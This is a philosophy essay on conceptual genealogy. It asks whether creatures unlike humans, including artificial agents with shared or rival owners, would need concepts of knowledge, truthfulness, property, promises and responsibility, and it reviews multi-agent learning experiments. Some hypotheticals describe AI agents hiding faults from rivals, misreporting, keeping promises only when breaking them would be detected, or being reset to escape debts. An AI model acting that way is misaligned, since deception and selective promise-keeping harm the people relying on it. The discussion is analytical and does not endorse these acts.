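A genealogy gives people a reason to keep a concept only if they have the need that the concept meets. Craig, Hume and Williams describe needs that seem very widespread, so it is tempting to conclude that any creatures who live together would have to think in terms of knowledge, property or obligation. The argument for this conclusion has three steps:

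1. All agents with certain features have a certain need.
2. Only this concept, or one very like it, would meet that need.
3. So all agents with those features need this concept, or one very like it.

The argument is valid, but its premises can be true and barely informative. If the "certain features" include everything true of human beings, the conclusion may apply only to human beings. If "very like it" covers anything that would meet the need, the second premise is trivial. The argument is interesting only if the list of features is short and the range of acceptable concepts is narrow.

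Philip Kitcher's account of ethics assumes a fair amount about what the agents are like. Kitcher (2012) thinks people have been working ethics out together for tens of thousands of years, in response to needs that "lie deep in our human characteristics". In *The Ethical Project*, he traces these needs to the fact that our ancestors were inclined to help one another, but not reliably enough for small groups to live in peace. Creatures who never helped each other, or always did, would not have had this problem. His account could therefore be true of every human society and still give us no reason to expect ethics anywhere else.

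### What it takes to need something

Needs are in some ways more objective than wants. Queloz points out that nobody can decide to need something, and that people can have needs they are unaware of. A person can also want a thing for a quality it doesn't have, but can need it only for a quality it has. A traveller may want a charm because he thinks it keeps bears away, but if it doesn't, he does not need it for that purpose.

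To say that someone needs a thing is to say that she will suffer serious harm without it, and people disagree about what counts as serious harm. Queloz therefore concedes that a genealogy shows what people need only relative to assumptions about the agents' concerns, capacities and circumstances. *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, also by Queloz, ties the need for a concept to the same three things.

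An agent's needs depend on its aims, abilities and surroundings together. A man needs reading glasses because he wants to read, has weak eyes and lives among small print. If any one of these changed, he would stop needing glasses. Similarly, Craig's inquirer needs an informant because she wants to cross the ford, cannot see it from where she is and has neighbours who have been there.

Some needs depend less than others on what people happen to want. A village that gave up fishing for farming would need ploughs instead of boats, but it would still need to find out where things are and to avoid fighting over them. Queloz calls these last two needs structural, because they arise from the relations between people's more particular needs.

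Queloz makes this point about human beings, and it applies only partly to other agents. Any agent with a lasting aim does better if it knows the facts that bear on that aim, so the need for information depends on very little else about the agent. The need to avoid conflict depends on more. If one kind of creature lived on sunlight and another on minerals from the sea bed, they might have nothing to fight about. A structural need can therefore persist through great changes in what agents want but disappear when they live differently.

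Queloz adds that if a form of life differs too much from ours, we can no longer understand it as a variation on human life. This seems true, but it limits what we could recognise as human, not what kinds of agents there could be.

### Liberty and the different meanings of "we"

Williams's essay on liberty, which Queloz uses as his example, shows how easily a philosopher can build the desired conclusion into the description of the agents. A simple defence of liberalism is that people need freedom and liberal states protect it. Everyone may need freedom in some sense, but not in a sense strong enough to favour a liberal state over its historical rivals. The defence works only if people need a much more demanding kind of freedom, which Williams calls autonomy. But the idea that they need autonomy is a liberal one that developed alongside liberal states, so the argument will convince only those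 who are already liberals.

Williams starts instead from what he calls primitive freedom, which is not having other people stop you from doing what you want. He can hardly make sense of people who never minded such interference. When people all pursue their own desires, they get in each other's way and quarrel about where one person's freedom ends and another's begins, so they need somebody with the power to settle these quarrels. But someone who merely forces everyone to obey is no different from a successful bandit, so people also need concepts for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate power, and an account that explains to each person why the ruler may coerce them.

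So far, the story need not mention liberty, and it could say that God appointed the king. Williams thinks that truthful inquiry has discredited many such stories for modern people, so that "we start, in a sense, with less". On his view, this leaves modern people with fewer ways to justify restricting what a person wants to do, and so with a stronger presumption in favour of letting her do it.

A devout monarchist might deny that honest inquiry has discredited her reasons for obeying the king. Williams has to disagree with her, because he holds that modern people have a better grasp of the truth about this. But he can admit that his argument would give a community of such monarchists no special concern with liberty, since he set out to explain why liberty is a value "for us in our world".

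Elsewhere, in a passage that Queloz quotes, Williams warns that it matters a great deal who "we" are. Philosophers may mean any creature we could conceive of understanding, all human beings, or only people who share something like a modern outlook. The "we" in his genealogy of liberty changes from stage to stage. Almost any agent with desires might mind being obstructed. The need to tell rulers from bandits arises among people who live under somebody's power, and the special concern with liberty arises among people who no longer believe in the divine right of kings. One genealogy can therefore begin with a very general need and end with one that only some societies have.

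A philosopher can also keep a model but change his mind about whom it applies to. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. Queloz notes that Rawls first presented this model as a view of the human situation from outside time. He later used it for a problem specific to modern societies, whose members disagree deeply about how to live. We have to check which real agents meet a model's assumptions to find out how widely it applies.

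### Creatures with shells

We can find out which assumptions a need rests on by imagining creatures of whom they are false, as Hume did when he imagined people who had everything they could want. In chapter 9 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart lists five truisms about human beings and their world. He thinks they give any society that aims to survive a reason to have certain rules:

- People can injure and kill each other.
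- They are roughly equal in power, since even the strongest must sometimes sleep.
- They care about others to a limited extent, so they are neither devils nor angels.
- The things they need are scarce, and most take work to produce.
- Their understanding and strength of will are limited, so some of them will break useful rules for a quick gain.

Hart then notes that some animals have shells that make them almost immune from attack by their own kind. If people were like that, they would lose the most obvious reason for forbidding killing. If they could also take food from the air, as plants do, they would not need rules to protect crops. Hart concludes that such rules are necessary for creatures like us, though not for every conceivable creature. Even this assumes that we want to live, as Hart acknowledges.

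But many of the needs would remain after both changes. Suppose these shelled creatures live on air, cannot hurt each other and love music. They would still need to find out where tonight's concert was. Only those who had passed the place could tell them, so they would have a use for good informants. If a piece took four players, each would want assurance that the other three would turn up, so they would also have a use for promises.

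Creatures changed in the ways Hart imagines would still have obligations in Williams's sense, because they would need to count on each other, if only to arrive on time and keep quiet at concerts. Hart's changes take away what are probably our most important obligations, but the concept of obligation would still be useful. Only creatures who could not affect each other in any way they minded would have no need for it.

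### Other ways to meet a need

Even if agents have a need, they may meet it with a functional equivalent instead of this concept. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised this as a general problem for functional explanations in *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959). The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski had claimed that magic was indispensable in the societies he studied because it gave people confidence in important and dangerous tasks. Hempel objected that if people need confidence, it follows at most that something provides it, which need not be magic.

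In *Defending Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse-Engineering*, Queloz (2024) responds to critics of his book, including Prescott-Couch, who worries that needs do not determine the content of our concepts. Queloz acknowledges such a gap in Williams's story, since the need to distinguish good government from bad does not determine which concepts people will use to do it.

A genealogist can sometimes show that a supposed alternative contains the original concept under another name. Suppose a village stopped talking about who knows things and kept an official list of whom to ask on each subject. Whoever kept the list would have to decide who belonged on it and cross off anyone who proved unreliable, using much the same standard as Craig's inquirers. But if the villagers built a bridge, they could stop asking about the ford without relying on the concept of knowledge under another name.

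Other alternatives are beyond the agents' abilities. If the clerk who could replace money in Menger's market checked every possible three-way swap, he would have to consider 240 among 10 traders and more than 332 million among 1,000. A slow clerk could replace money only in the small market, but a faster clerk, or one with a better method, might manage both. So in the argument for generality, the conception of the agent determines both what the agents need and what else could meet that need.

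Agents' beliefs can also rule out alternative ways of meeting a need. The story that God appointed the king cannot serve the same function as liberty for people who no longer believe it, even if it served their ancestors well.

Where these replies fail, the genealogist can conclude only that the agents need this concept or some equivalent. That conclusion is less informative the more equivalents there are, and Hume's rules of property have a great many.

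### Same role or same things

Darwin imagined a case in which it is harder to tell whether two communities have the same concept. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience if it became nearly as intelligent as a human. He reasoned that the social instincts are always present, whereas hunger and anger pass. An animal that remembered giving in to a passing desire, against an instinct it still felt, would be dissatisfied with itself and resolve to do better.

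Another social species with a conscience might feel obliged to do things we would find strange. Darwin thought that if people were reared under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question". Darwin doubted this in his second edition, pointing to human societies that killed baby girls. Those societies show that thinking creatures do not always find a milder solution, but Sidgwick is surely right that they can look for one, since a bee that could ask why the brothers had to die might discover that the only reason was a shortage of food.

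These people may share our concept of duty. Perhaps they use their word for whatever members of a community must be able to count on from each other, and a hive that cannot feed everyone through the winter has to count on its workers to kill their brothers. They would then be applying our concept in different circumstances, just as people in Norway and Kenya both dress for the weather but wear different clothes. Or perhaps their word applies to killing brothers whatever the effect on the hive. It would then guide their actions as "duty" guides ours, but pick out different acts.

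Matti Eklund's 2017 book, *Choosing Normative Concepts*, is about the second possibility. His *Reply to Bykvist and Olson* (2019) restates the book's central scenario, in which a community has concepts with the same normative roles as ours but different extensions, meaning that they apply to different things. He explains normative roles in terms of guiding action and motivating people, but does not define them exactly. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on the book describes a concept's role as roughly what follows from applying it. For example, once someone concludes that she ought to do something, she can stop deliberating, and others may criticise her if she does not do it. Eklund's scenario keeps these consequences the same and changes the conditions for applying the concept.

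The reviewer uses the example of a "Bad Guy", whose normative concepts differ from ours, to explain why the roles have to match. If his concepts were only the rules of a horrible game that he loved playing, we could criticise him for playing it. The puzzle arises when his "ought" settles what he does, just as ours settles what we do.

Suppose that in Adam and Ruth's village people ought to keep their promises unless something prevents them. In a village across the river, people "ought" to break a promise whenever this does more good than harm, counted in sacks of corn. Adam has promised Ruth a day's help, which is worth 6 sacks to her, and then gets a chance to make 8 sacks more than he would by helping her. He ought to help Ruth in his own village, but across the river he "ought" to take the 8 sacks, and people there would blame him if he didn't.

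Each village can truly say, in its own sense of "ought", that it does what it ought to do. If we ask which "ought" people ought to use, we have to ask in one village's sense or the other's, and each village will probably answer in its own favour. This is a problem for realists who think that reality itself favours some ways of acting, because they need to say more than that our way is right in *our* sense.

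One response is to deny that such a community is possible. *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* describes a view on which two concepts with the same normative role must ascribe the same property. The two villages would then be talking about the same property, and at least one of them would be wrong about it. If that view is false, there can be what the paper, following Kris McDaniel, calls conflicting alternatives.

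Justin Clarke-Doane arrived at a similar problem from the philosophy of mathematics. A pluralist about geometry says that Euclid's geometry and its rivals each truly describe a different kind of space, so there is no further question about which is true. Clarke-Doane's challenge concerns the same sort of pluralism about normative matters, and Eklund thinks it is in effect the challenge in his own book. But pluralism is harder to accept in ethics, because Adam can't both help Ruth and take the 8 sacks, whereas a mathematician can study both geometries.

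### Whether all ethical concepts are on a par

Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, gives a reason to doubt that reality could settle the choice between the two villages. He distinguishes whether a judgement is true from whether it uses the right concepts, which he calls its fit. Roughly, a striker in football is offside if she is nearer to the opponents' goal than their second-last player when a teammate passes the ball. This depends only on where the players are, but a referee uses the concept because people enjoy the game it produces. The 1866 rule referred to the third-last player instead, and nothing outside human beings makes the present rule better than the old one.

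Many philosophers think that some concepts, such as "electron", fit the world independently of us, because electrons form a real category in nature whether or not anybody has a word for it. Dasgupta argues that this kind of fit contains a normative element that does not reduce to natural facts. He does not believe in anything normative of that kind, so he concludes that no concept fits independently of us. If he is right, no ethical concept has this kind of fit, including either village's "ought". Ethics would be no worse off than physics in this respect, since "electron" would not have it either.

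Dasgupta connects fit with what Williams called the absolute conception of the world, which any investigators might reach, even ones very different from us. Williams thought it would not include the colour green, because not every competent observer would have that concept.

A genealogist asks whether every investigator would need a concept, which is a different question from whether the concept corresponds to a category in nature. Investigators very unlike us might all need to recognise good informants if they divided up the work and compared their results, even though the concept of a good informant would not appear in their physics.

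### What a genealogist can reply

Dasgupta's example also suggests an answer to Eklund. Players can have good reasons to prefer today's offside rule, even though all these reasons concern the players. Similarly, a genealogist can ask what each "ought" does for the people who use it and whether it meets needs that both communities have.

Take Hume's two farmers again. Ruth gives up 2 sacks if she helps Adam today, and she gains 6 if he helps her tomorrow. If she can expect no other benefit, helping him is worthwhile only if he returns the favour more than one time in three. In their own village, she can be almost sure he will. Suppose that across the river something better turns up for Adam one day in five. Ruth can then count on him four times out of five, and she still gains 2.8 sacks on average. But in a third village, where people "ought" to break every promise, she would have no reason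 to help him, and both would be worse off.

A genealogist's strongest reply seems to be that, although we can imagine a community whose "ought" applies to any acts we like, many of these concepts would serve its members very badly if they need to rely on each other. The reply also explains why real communities might agree about a good deal, without supposing that reality favours what they agree on.

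Nobody seems to have made quite this reply to Eklund. Williams died in 2003, and Craig and Fricker published their genealogies well before Eklund's book came out. Queloz comes closest, because he argues that people should judge concepts by what they need, but he mainly uses it to assess the concepts people already have.

The reply rules out some concepts but leaves more than one acceptable. If Adam gains 8 sacks one day in five, he is on average 1.6 sacks better off across the river than at home, while Ruth is 1.2 sacks worse off. The need to rely on others does not determine whether this small joint gain is an improvement when Ruth loses by it, so the first two villages could still disagree about promises even if they agreed on all the numbers.

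Someone troubled by Eklund's problem may also object that it arises again for the concept of a reason. The genealogist says that people have a *reason* to use concepts that meet their needs, but the village across the river might have a different concept of a reason. She can answer that Ruth's corn will in fact rot if nobody helps her, and that people in both villages want to save their corn. This does not show that reality favours either village's concepts, but a genealogist need not claim that it does. Her argument has force only for agents who want the corn or have other projects that their neighbours could help or spoil.

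## Which of these concepts artificial agents would need

An artificial social agent is an AI system that pursues goals and must deal repeatedly with other agents, artificial or human. Suppose a chain of shops uses an AI system to deliver its bread. The system has problems much like those of Hume's farmers if it has to hire lorries from other companies' systems, but not if it controls every lorry itself.

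Craig, Williams, Fricker, Hume and Pettit developed their accounts for people. Queloz has started to apply the method to AI in two talks, *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language* and *Inventorship and IP after Knowledge-Creating AI*, but he considers which concepts people need to deal with AI systems. One has to extend the older accounts to find out which concepts the systems would need among themselves.

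### Goals without feelings

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. He thinks firms and states meet this definition, as people and animals do, because we cannot explain what they do without treating them as agents. He also suggests that a firm is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics.

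The example of companies supports the idea that agents without feelings could use some of these concepts, since companies own property and keep contracts but have no feelings of their own. But companies consist of people, who may be ashamed to break the company's word. List considers a similar worry, that an organisation responds to moral reasons only because its members do. He answers that it does not matter how the organisation responds, as long as it does. That seems right about organisations, but it leaves open whether a system with no human members could respond to moral reasons.

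An artificial agent may suffer no harm when it fails at a task such as delivering bread, so "need" must have a weaker sense here. An agent needs a concept in this sense if it would do much worse at its goals without that concept or an equivalent. This is enough to explain why agents would use the concept, but it does not show that anyone should care whether they succeed.

### The conditions for each concept

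The second column of the table lists the genealogies' assumptions about their agents. The last two columns contain inferences that are not in the genealogies.

| Concept | What the agents must be like | Whether artificial agents are like this | What might replace the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | They have separate information, rely on each other for it and recommend informants to strangers | Yes, if each keeps its own records; no, if all read one memory | Direct access to records, or a figure for how often an informant is right |
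| Truthfulness | They have private information, their interests partly conflict and they often fail to detect lies | Yes, if rivals own them; mostly not, if they share a goal | Inspection of records, deposits, or a design that cannot misreport |
| Testimonial justice | They judge strangers by generalisations, and something stops them correcting false ones; the speaker can suffer a wrong | They can generalise badly, but it is unclear whether anyone can wrong them | Random checks on informants they usually ignore |
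| Property and promises | They want scarce goods, cannot simply overpower each other, trade over time and recognise whoever breaks a promise | Computing time is scarce, but their identities last only if someone maintains them | Locks, a central timetable, or automatic payment |
| Responsibility | They can follow shared standards and change in response to reproach | They can change their behaviour, but nobody has shown that they feel remorse | Repair, exclusion, or making the owner pay |

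Most of the answers in the third column depend on the agents' circumstances. Two hypothetical societies, with invented figures, illustrate the differences.

### Copies that share a memory and a goal

A water company runs 100 copies of one system, each at a different pumping station. Every copy records what it detects in a single memory that all the copies can read at once, and all aim to keep the same city supplied.

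To find out whether the river is rising at station 40, copy 12 looks up the reading instead of asking who knows. The sensor there may have failed, so the copies still need to mark how reliable each reading is, but each copy can look up the exact reliability figure and decide whether it is good enough for its task.

All this assumes the memory is up to date. If the copies merged their memories only once an hour, copy 12 might have to ask copy 40 what had happened in the last fifty minutes. Even then, copy 12 would need to know only who was there, since all the copies have the same abilities and goal.

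Copies of the same artificial agent are bad at correcting each other. Suppose that an observer mistakes a shadow for a blocked gate one time in ten. Three people whose errors are independent will all make this mistake only one time in 1,000. Three copies that process the same picture in the same way will all make it one time in ten, and consulting more copies won't help.

Gudmunsen (2023) makes a similar argument about humanity in *Artificial Moral Agency*. People correct many of each other's biases through science and other institutions, but they cannot correct a bias that everybody has. Gudmunsen thinks artificial agents could help if they have a nature of their own and do not just repeat what we think. By the same reasoning, the copies should sometimes consult a person or a system of a different design. They cannot read an outsider's memory, so they face Craig's problem of judging whether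 the outsider is a good informant.

None of the copies has any reason to lie, because they share a goal. Sharing a design would not be enough. If the company told each copy to keep *its own* reservoir as full as possible, they would compete for the river, and copy 12 would gain if the others believed it was short of water. Lying would still be difficult for it while the others could read its water level.

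The copies have little use for property or promises. If two of them want the same repair crew, they need a timetable but not a right to the crew. If copy 12 plans to open a gate at six, it can record the plan and change it later. If another copy has emptied a canal in the meantime, copy 12 will take that into account, because damage to the other copy's work also sets back their shared goal. In Pettit's terms, reports are enough for them, and they never have to pledge anything.

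Suppose copy 12 mistakes a shadow for a blocked gate and floods a field. There is no point in blaming copy 12 in particular, since any of the others would have done the same in its place. The company needs to find the flaw and correct it in all 100. List describes Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal that robots carry an "ethical black box", which would help by recording what a robot detected and what was going on inside it, as a flight recorder does for an aircraft.

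### Agents with rival owners

Suppose five companies each run an agent in the same data centre, where computing time is scarce. Each agent works for its owner's profit and keeps its records private. The agents expect to deal with each other for years.

Agent A wants to know whether a cooling fault will shut down half the centre tonight. Agent B deals with the repair firm and may have heard. Since A cannot read B's records, it has to judge whether B is a good informant. It may also recommend B to agent C, which has more to lose from a wrong answer. A could tell C that B has been right about such faults 92 times in 100. But A will have no such figure for a new kind of question, and C may not trust a figure from a rival. These agents would therefore have some use for a public way to mark which informants anyone can safely rely on.

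B may benefit from hiding the fault, just as Williams's hunter may benefit from hiding the deer. Unlike the hunter, B can let the others read its memory. If A can read the repair firm's messages in B's log, A does not have to rely on B's account of them.

But B's owner will not want a rival to read the rest of the log, which includes the owner's prices and customers. A neutral inspector could read the log instead and tell A only whether it mentions a fault. A would then have to trust the inspector. The log also cannot show whether the repair firm was right, or whether B keeps a second log. Inspection would reduce the number of agents A has to trust, but the remaining agents would have to be honest even when a bribe was large and detection unlikely.

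B's owner could also build an agent that cannot misreport, but could later replace it with one that lies. A therefore needs some assurance about the owner, and Williams's problem comes up again among the people who run the companies.

The agents could also develop something like prejudice. Suppose C has learned that agents of an older design are usually wrong about prices. Agent D has this design but much better data. Because C ignores D, it never finds out how good D's reports are. C could solve this by checking one in twenty of the reports it would otherwise ignore. After 400 reports from D, it would have checked 20, which is enough to notice that D is usually right. This solution is a routine rather than a virtue. It would work unless C's owner had told it to favour certain business partners whatever the evidence. If C kept ignoring D, it would lose information, but it would wrong D only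 if D had some claim to be believed.

As for property, a processor doing one agent's work cannot do another's at the same time, so the agents can come into conflict over it as Hume's farmers could over corn. The data centre might prevent this by locking each agent out of the others' hours. The agents would then not have to respect each other's property, but somebody would still have to allocate the hours. The locks would also have to hold, because an agent that could break them all without fear of the others would have no selfish reason to accept rules of property, just as Hume thought that people would owe no justice to creatures too weak to resist them.

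These agents could use much more of human ethics than the water company's copies, even if both ran the same software. If the five companies merged and pooled their records and profits, most of the difference would disappear. So for many of these needs, separate information and separate interests matter more than human biology. Such agents still might not need our concepts, because they can open their records and lock up their goods in ways that people cannot.

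### Promises by agents that owners can copy or reset

Suppose an hour of computing time is worth 3 to an agent on a busy night and 1 on a quiet night. Tonight agent A is quiet and agent B is busy, and tomorrow it will be the other way round. If A lends B 50 hours tonight and B returns them tomorrow, each gives up hours worth 50 to it and gets hours worth 150, so each is 100 better off. B could save 50 by not returning the hours, but A would then stop lending to it, and B would miss a gain of 100 from every later exchange. As long as neither knows which exchange will be the last, B has a good reason to keep its promise.

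B's owner may be able to avoid the debt by deleting B and starting the same software under a new name with a clean record. If this costs 5, the owner comes out 45 ahead. The other agents could charge every newcomer an entry fee of 60, so that a new name would cost more than it saved. An honest newcomer would recover the fee in its first exchange. The other agents could also treat the debt as the owner's, which is probably simpler, because a company cannot usually change its identity so cheaply.

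Forgetting is easier to deal with. Even if the owner erases B's memory every midnight, A can still rely on B to repay a loan if B consults a public list of debts and pays whatever it owes. Companies already work like this, since a contract can outlast every employee who remembers signing it. A promise requires a lasting record and an agent disposed to act on it, but nobody has to remember making it.

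People have never had to decide who owes a debt after the debtor is copied. Suppose that B borrows 50 hours from A, and B's owner then makes it into ten agents. A will get back 500 hours if each of them owes the whole debt, and nothing if none of them owes anything. The agents could adopt a rule that the ten owe 50 hours between them, much as heirs may have to pay an estate's debts out of what they inherit.

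It is harder to see how these agents could blame each other. If B breaks a promise and then loses its memory, it can read a complaint and behave differently, but it cannot look back with remorse on what it did. Copying makes blame even harder to apply. A would be sensible to stop lending to every copy of B, because they will probably all act alike, but copies made before B broke its promise have done nothing wrong. Such agents might care less about who was to blame than about which versions of the software break promises.

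### Whether such agents could commit themselves

*Aliens in the Space of Reasons?* (Heinrichs and Knell, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that a public mark for reliable informants would amount to a concept of knowledge. Heinrichs and Knell follow the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who hold that someone who claims to know something takes on a duty to give reasons for it. If Alice tells Bob that it will rain this afternoon, she has to be ready to say how she knows. Bob may cancel his barbecue because of what she said, and if Carol asks him why, he may refer her to Alice.

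This resembles Craig's account of recommending informants, except that the informant has to answer for what she says. Heinrichs and Knell think AI systems only appear to answer for what they say. A program may tell you that a mole is harmless, and you may rely on that, but the program has not committed itself to anything. They therefore regard such systems as very sophisticated tools, though they allow that this could change.

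Heinrichs and Knell contrast a bookseller, who can discuss a book she recommends, with an online shop's recommendation system, which can't. The example is dated, because chatbots now defend their recommendations at length. But Heinrichs and Knell also warn that having a conversation is not the same as exchanging reasons, and a chatbot may have nothing at stake in what it says.

In Pettit's account, Adam stakes his reputation when he commits himself, by giving up excuses that would have protected it. B could similarly stake 50 hours by telling A that there is no cooling fault and agreeing to forfeit the hours if there is one. According to Heinrichs and Knell, Brandom thinks that taking on a commitment can consist in how members of a community penalise one another, so he might accept that B has committed itself. Heinrichs and Knell are sceptical of this view, and think that to take on a commitment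 an agent would have to understand itself as standing in normative relationships with others.

A can reasonably rely on B whether or not B has made a commitment, because B has so much to lose. The distinction matters more once B has misled A. If B never made a commitment, A has lost some computing time but has no more grounds for resentment than Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk, would have had if he had slept in.

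### Agents that live among people

Artificial agents that deal with people may need human concepts even if they could do without them when dealing only with each other. An agent that borrows from Ruth has to know what she will expect if it says "I promise". It could learn this without regarding promises as binding, just as a traveller can learn what the locals consider blasphemous without sharing their religion.

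But this would not be enough for Ruth. An agent that could predict exactly when she would discover a broken promise, and kept its promises only in those cases, would be Hume's sensible knave with better information. She needs the agent to give weight to its promises even when she would not find out if it broke them. The agent itself may not need this, so any reason to build it that way comes from her need or from its owner's wish for customers who trust it.

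People also need concepts for deciding which systems to rely on. Queloz's example is understanding. We say that a person understands something if she grasps how it hangs together and can handle new cases. We then trust her on the subject, but we also take her to be conscious and responsible for what she says. Queloz thinks that some AI systems meet enough of the conditions to deserve some of that trust, but he does not think we should also assume they are conscious. He argues that people who insist on speaking only of "pattern-matching" will still have to distinguish reliable from unreliable pattern-matching, and will end up drawing the same conclusions in other words.

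The concept of knowledge could change in the same way, so that "the system knows" would mean that people can rely on the system, but not that they insult it by disbelieving it. Heinrichs and Knell would probably object. They describe a doctor who uses a system so complex that nobody can check its diagnosis. She cannot explain the diagnosis to her patient, so they suggest that she should perhaps not treat it as evidence. This seems too strict. If the system has been right about 97 of the last 100 such patients, she has a good reason to take its diagnosis seriously, and Craig's inquirers rely on signs of this sort. But she can't tell from that record whether the system is wrong about this patient, and an explanation might help her do so.

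When an AI system does serious harm, people will want to hold someone responsible. List uses an example from Pettit to show how this can fail. Almost 200 people died in 1987 when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel. An inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible in proportion to the disaster. List expects AI to create more of these responsibility gaps, for instance when a driverless car injures someone even though everybody who built and operated it was careful.

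A gap of this kind does not make the car responsible, any more than it would make a hurricane responsible. For List, an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has the information it needs, and controls what it does. He thinks an AI system could in principle meet these conditions, even without being conscious. He would allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if they met the conditions or if someone else took full responsibility for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that agreements to transfer liability are likely to fill the gap only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible.

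Queloz's discussion of inventors suggests another approach. A Swiss court ruled in 2025 that an AI system could not be an inventor, because an invention must come from the intellectual work of a human being. Queloz notes that people who invent with AI may now do very little of this work. He proposes separating the functions that the concept of an inventor has served, so that we no longer expect one concept to serve them all. He prefers this to calling the system an inventor or keeping a requirement that has lost its content.

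Queloz does not apply this to responsibility, but one could. After the driverless car injures someone, the owner can pay compensation even if he was not at fault, as List notes in discussing strict liability. The manufacturer can change the car to prevent a recurrence. But the victim may also want whoever injured her to understand what it was like for her. If the people involved were careful and the car feels nothing, nobody can offer her remorse, and more money would not replace it.

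List takes a similar approach to property and contracts. A university can own buildings and employ people because this helps it do useful work, not because the university matters in itself. He would give AI systems such rights only if this benefited beings that do matter in themselves, and he thinks a being must have at least the potential for conscious experience to matter in this way. On this view, a system could own something because people needed it to, even if the system itself had no need for property.

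People who build such agents also have to decide which moral concepts to give them. List describes two methods, programming moral rules into a system and training it on examples of good decisions. Gudmunsen doubts that methods like these would generally produce moral agents, because a system that defers to human judgement is not responsible for its choices, and designed systems usually lack autonomy. Gudmunsen thinks letting artificial agents evolve is more promising. They might then offer a view of morality that does not come from us. But Ruth has reason to prefer a system trained on human examples, because she can more easily predict what it will do with her corn.

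If Dasgupta is right that no ethical concept fits the world independently of us, the builders have to decide which concepts the agents need by considering what each would do and for whom. Among the agents in the data centre, it might suit everyone if a borrower could always compensate the lender instead of returning the hours. But a hospital that had reserved the same hours to plan an operation would need the hours themselves, so an agent that dealt with both the hospital and other agents would have to treat its promise to the hospital differently.

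## What experiments with artificial agents show

Researchers have put artificial agents into situations much like those of Craig's inquirers and Hume's farmers. Many of these experiments use language models, programs that learn to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. If a language model says that the shepherd "knows" the ford is safe, we can tell that people write about knowledge, but not whether the model would have needed the concept if it had not learned from human writing. Similarly, a child can learn to use the word "dragon" correctly from fairy tales without needing to keep track of dragons.

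Agents that researchers train from scratch are a better test. In reinforcement learning, a program begins by acting more or less at random, receives points for some actions, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. It has not been trained on human writing, so if it starts to punish cheats, it did not copy this from people. But the researchers still decide what earns points, what the agents can observe and what signals they can send, so they can build the result into the experiment, just as a genealogist can build it into a state of nature.

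### Behaviour, convention and concept

Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor and both move to their left. If each has a wheel that pulls to the left, this is only a behaviour. If each moves left because the others do, and moving right would have worked as well if they all did it, this is a convention. To have a concept of right of way, the robots would also need to recognise who has it and draw conclusions from that. Using the same classification for several purposes, or at a junction they had never met in training, would be good evidence that they had the concept.

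Agents can coordinate without interpreting signals in the same way, as the title of *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) suggests. In its experiments, a sender and a receiver were in separate environments and shared almost nothing except the signal and the reward. The researchers recorded whether the agents coordinated and, separately, whether their interpretations matched.

### Learning to enforce a taboo

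In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained populations of 12 agents to gather berries in a simple two-dimensional world, with eight playing at a time. A berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to get only 1 point from each berry. Agents could also fire a beam at each other, which took 20 points from the attacker and 35 from the target.

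Some populations had no rules. In others, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent who ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and anyone who hit that agent with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In a third group, a harmless berry was taboo as well as the poisonous one.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because they had eaten many other berries by the time it took effect. With a taboo, they learned first to punish and then to avoid the berry that got them punished. The pointless extra taboo helped because it created more offenders, which gave the agents more practice at punishing. The researchers divided the training into ten periods. In the fourth, fifth and sixth, populations with both taboos earned significantly more than those with one, though the result for the sixth was not significant under a stricter statistical test.

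This bears on the need of Pettit's people to respond somehow to those who fall short of shared standards. It also supports Prescott-Couch's complaint that genealogists look at concepts one at a time. Someone who studied only the taboo on the harmless berry would find no benefit in avoiding that berry, and might miss that the taboo helped the agents enforce the other taboo.

But the researchers chose the taboos, supplied the change of colour and rewarded the agents for punishing. In an earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) say that they do not need to assume that the agents can understand the concept of a rule. The agents treat an offender as a target worth 15 points. They can also comply with a taboo just to protect their score. Eating the harmless taboo berry earns 4 points and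 being caught loses 35, so an agent gains on average by eating it whenever the chance of punishment is below about 11 per cent. This behaviour would suit Hume's sensible knave, who breaks a rule when he expects to gain by it.

Köster and colleagues also put trained agents in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. The trained agents still avoided the berry and attacked the marked agent, as they had in the larger world. This is a kind of generalisation, but an agent that has only one response to a mark need not have a concept of an offence. Human punishment may often be equally simple. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, people tend to feel good when they see familiar behaviour and bad when they see unfamiliar behaviour, and much of their friendliness or hostility follows from this.

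In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents worked out rules by observing what others did. They converged on shared rules without punishment, even when no shared rules existed at the start. These agents come closer to having a concept of a rule, because they represent rules and infer them from evidence. But the researchers gave them this ability and did not explain why an agent would be motivated to comply.

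### Property and promises

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) shows that agents can also learn by trial and error to keep others out of part of a shared resource. For Hume, property depends on mutual restraint, as when farmers leave each other's corn alone because each expects the same in return. The agents' behavior is not yet property in this sense, since a thief also keeps others away from what he has taken.

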